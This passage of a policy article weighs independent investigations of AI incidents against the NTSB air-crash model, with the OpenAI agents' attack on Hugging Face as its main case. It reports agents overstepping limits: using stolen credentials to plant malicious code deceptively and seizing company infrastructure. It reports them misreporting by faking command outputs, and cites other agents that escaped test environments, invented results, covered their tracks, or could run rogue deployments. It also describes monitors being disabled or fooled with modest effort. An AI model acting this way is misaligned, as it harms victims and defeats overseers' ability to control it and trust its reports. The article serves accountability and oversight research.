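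No agent raised the alarm. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that mentioned telling a human in their reasoning.

### Using AI to read the evidence

If each transcript ran to five million tokens, or about 3.75 million words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need 250 hours to read it. Reading 1,300 transcripts would take about 160 working years. Wijk and colleagues therefore gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack.

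The researchers reported that one AI analyst overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face project under a harmless-looking description, and the AI summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The researchers noticed no lies, but they are not confident that they would have detected any. According to Mother Jones, Greenblatt, who worked on the inquiry for METR, told readers that he had no strong reason to suspect sabotage this time but expects that to change.

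The evidence was not entirely reliable either, because in at least 96 transcripts agents had replaced the true result of a command with a false one. OpenAI's monitoring logs may still have been intact, as the company says, because a log can accurately record a result that an agent has faked. All the fakes the researchers found were small, obvious tests, but a more convincing one would have been harder to spot.

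### Measured against the transport model

| | NTSB air crash investigation | METR and Redwood at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What starts it | The law, after an accident | An invitation from the company |
| Who sets the scope | The NTSB | OpenAI set the dates; the two sides agreed seven questions |
| Access | Wreckage, recorders, subpoenas | Data supplied by OpenAI, and interviews with nine researchers; no use of the main model |
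| Time | Usually one to two years | Six days on site; published after four weeks |
| Money | Public funds | No fee, but about $400,000 in free AI use from OpenAI |
| Control of publication | The NTSB | OpenAI could redact non-public information, except the basic scope and terms |
| Liability | No finding; the report can't be used in damages suits | No finding; no legal protection |
| Recommendations | Public, with follow-up | None; OpenAI's planned fixes were out of scope |

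The inquiry's biggest weakness is its scope. Its terms excluded the agents' unauthorised communication during training in May and June, and their takeover of part of OpenAI's own infrastructure between 13 and 19 July. They also excluded whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it arose in training, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and repairs were adequate. These are the questions whose answers would reveal unseen cases. Redwood's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, told The New York Times that the inquiry covered "arguably not even the most important parts".

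The redactions did less damage. OpenAI allowed only 30 direct quotations of the agents' reasoning, so the researchers paraphrased others. They state that nothing important to their conclusions is missing except where they say so. The wish to be invited back was a subtler pressure. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they considered whether their report might discourage companies from admitting outsiders, and that this affected judgement calls in the drafting, though they stand by their conclusions. NTSB investigators don't face this pressure, because an airline can't decline the next investigation.

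On speed, the inquiry compares well with the transport model. Hugging Face and other companies needed to know within weeks how such agents behave.

OpenAI has a reasonable case for how it handled the inquiry. It could have published after the first visit, but it invited the researchers back twice and raised their limit on AI use tenfold. A spokesperson said the collaboration set "an important precedent for the industry". OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), covers the whole two months, though in less depth. It attributes the breach partly to running tests without the company's usual safeguards, and cites a test result that models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold under ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. That would be very reassuring if it held for the model that led the attack, but the researchers' terms did not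 allow them to test OpenAI's claims, and OpenAI had locked that model away.

Wijk and colleagues also call the exercise an excellent precedent. That is fair for a first attempt, and the public knows far more because of the exercise. But it is weak evidence that OpenAI has fixed the problem, because the researchers never examined the fixes.

Anthropic has since agreed to broader terms for METR's investigation of Anthropic's own break-ins. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and lets staff share confidential information. METR had apparently not published its findings by early December.

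### Regular reviews by consent

An investigation that starts after a breach comes too late to protect the first victim. METR did not wait for a breach before investigating for its *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how the companies used them.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes METR's 44 incidents, in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by escaping test environments, inventing results or covering their tracks. METR took some from public documents, found others in its own tests, and received others privately from the companies. Outsiders would probably never have heard of the private ones. Like the database counts, the total doesn't show how often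 such incidents happen.

METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It judged that they could not hide a large one from an active investigation.

The review also tested the companies' defences. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that one of its researchers spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes, as they can read a model's reasoning.

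METR thinks it could repeat such reviews at intervals, which suits systems that companies use internally for months before release. But the companies can refuse a review, and they set different terms each time. Anthropic could veto publication of Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), and made no redactions. Two weeks later, it removed from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

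### Proposals for a permanent body

After the Hugging Face breach METR called for companies to log such incidents and open the worst to independent investigators. It wanted investigators to be able to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data, and it expected a full inquiry to take weeks or months. GovAI has also recommended independent investigations. Bills in Congress would go further by creating a public body or compelling companies to cooperate:

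- Senator Edward Markey's bill would create an independent board of five members, with subpoena power and a duty to publish its findings. ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe* adds that it would also run a voluntary, anonymised scheme for reporting near misses. The president would appoint the members and the Senate would confirm them, according to SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*.
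- The ROOT CAUSE Act, introduced on 18 November 2026 by Representatives Morgan Luttrell and Ritchie Torres, would place a board inside the government's cybersecurity agency. It would need a majority vote to open an investigation, as Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents* explains, and could neither regulate nor assign liability.
- The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to report incidents and preserve forensic records, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). A board with subpoenas would need those records to exist.

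A board created by statute would be harder to abolish than the Cyber Safety Review Board, though a president could still leave its seats empty. Both proposed boards are mainly for cyber incidents, so neither would have an obvious reason to examine a hiring program that marks down older applicants or a companion chatbot whose users become dependent on it. For deaths linked to chatbots, a coroner's investigation is still the nearest thing to an automatic one.

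**Cost.** Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 of AI time in six days. At that rate, an eight-week investigation (40 working days) would use about $2.7 million, and ten a year would use $27 million, not counting salaries. For comparison, the NTSB costs roughly $140 million a year. Such a program would cost little compared with what developers spend, and a levy on the largest developers could fund it without letting any company choose its investigator.

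Few people can interpret transcripts from thousands of agents, and AI companies pay most of them far more than a government could. The National Transportation Safety Board borrows engineers from manufacturers and has them work under its rules. This approach would work for AI incidents too, though the engineers may steer an inquiry away from their employer's mistakes. An investigation board could depend less on the company by having models from several developers read the same evidence and sending people to check wherever the models disagree.

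**Secrecy.** Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that the heavy redactions in November make METR's work harder to check. He argues that publishing what drives the company's progress would give rivals a roadmap and so increase the danger, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a serious argument for keeping some facts from the public, but it doesn't justify letting the company decide which ones. US law, for example, lets the NTSB publish a trade secret when safety requires it, after giving the owner notice.

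An investigator that holds several companies' secrets also becomes a target for attackers. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March 2026 and tried in May to reach internal data through a server METR had exposed by mistake. METR treated both as near misses and spent more on security.

The hardest question is what legal protection to give companies. As with safe harbours for incident reports, the danger is that it could weaken victims' claims. If a law kept everything given to the board out of court, a developer could put its logs beyond its victims' reach by handing them over.

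Aviation law avoids most of this. It excludes the NTSB's conclusions about probable cause from evidence, but lawyers can use its investigators' factual reports, and the flight data existed before the investigation began. Families can still fairly complain that the manufacturer's engineers see the evidence months before families do. The ROOT CAUSE Act's rule that reviews do not assign liability solves only part of the problem, because a report that blames nobody can still help a claimant prove a case.

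The best rule for AI would probably protect the board's conclusions and what staff tell its investigators, but let courts use logs and other existing records. Engineers could then speak fairly freely, and Hugging Face, or a patient whose data an agent had copied, would be better able to sue than if nobody had investigated.
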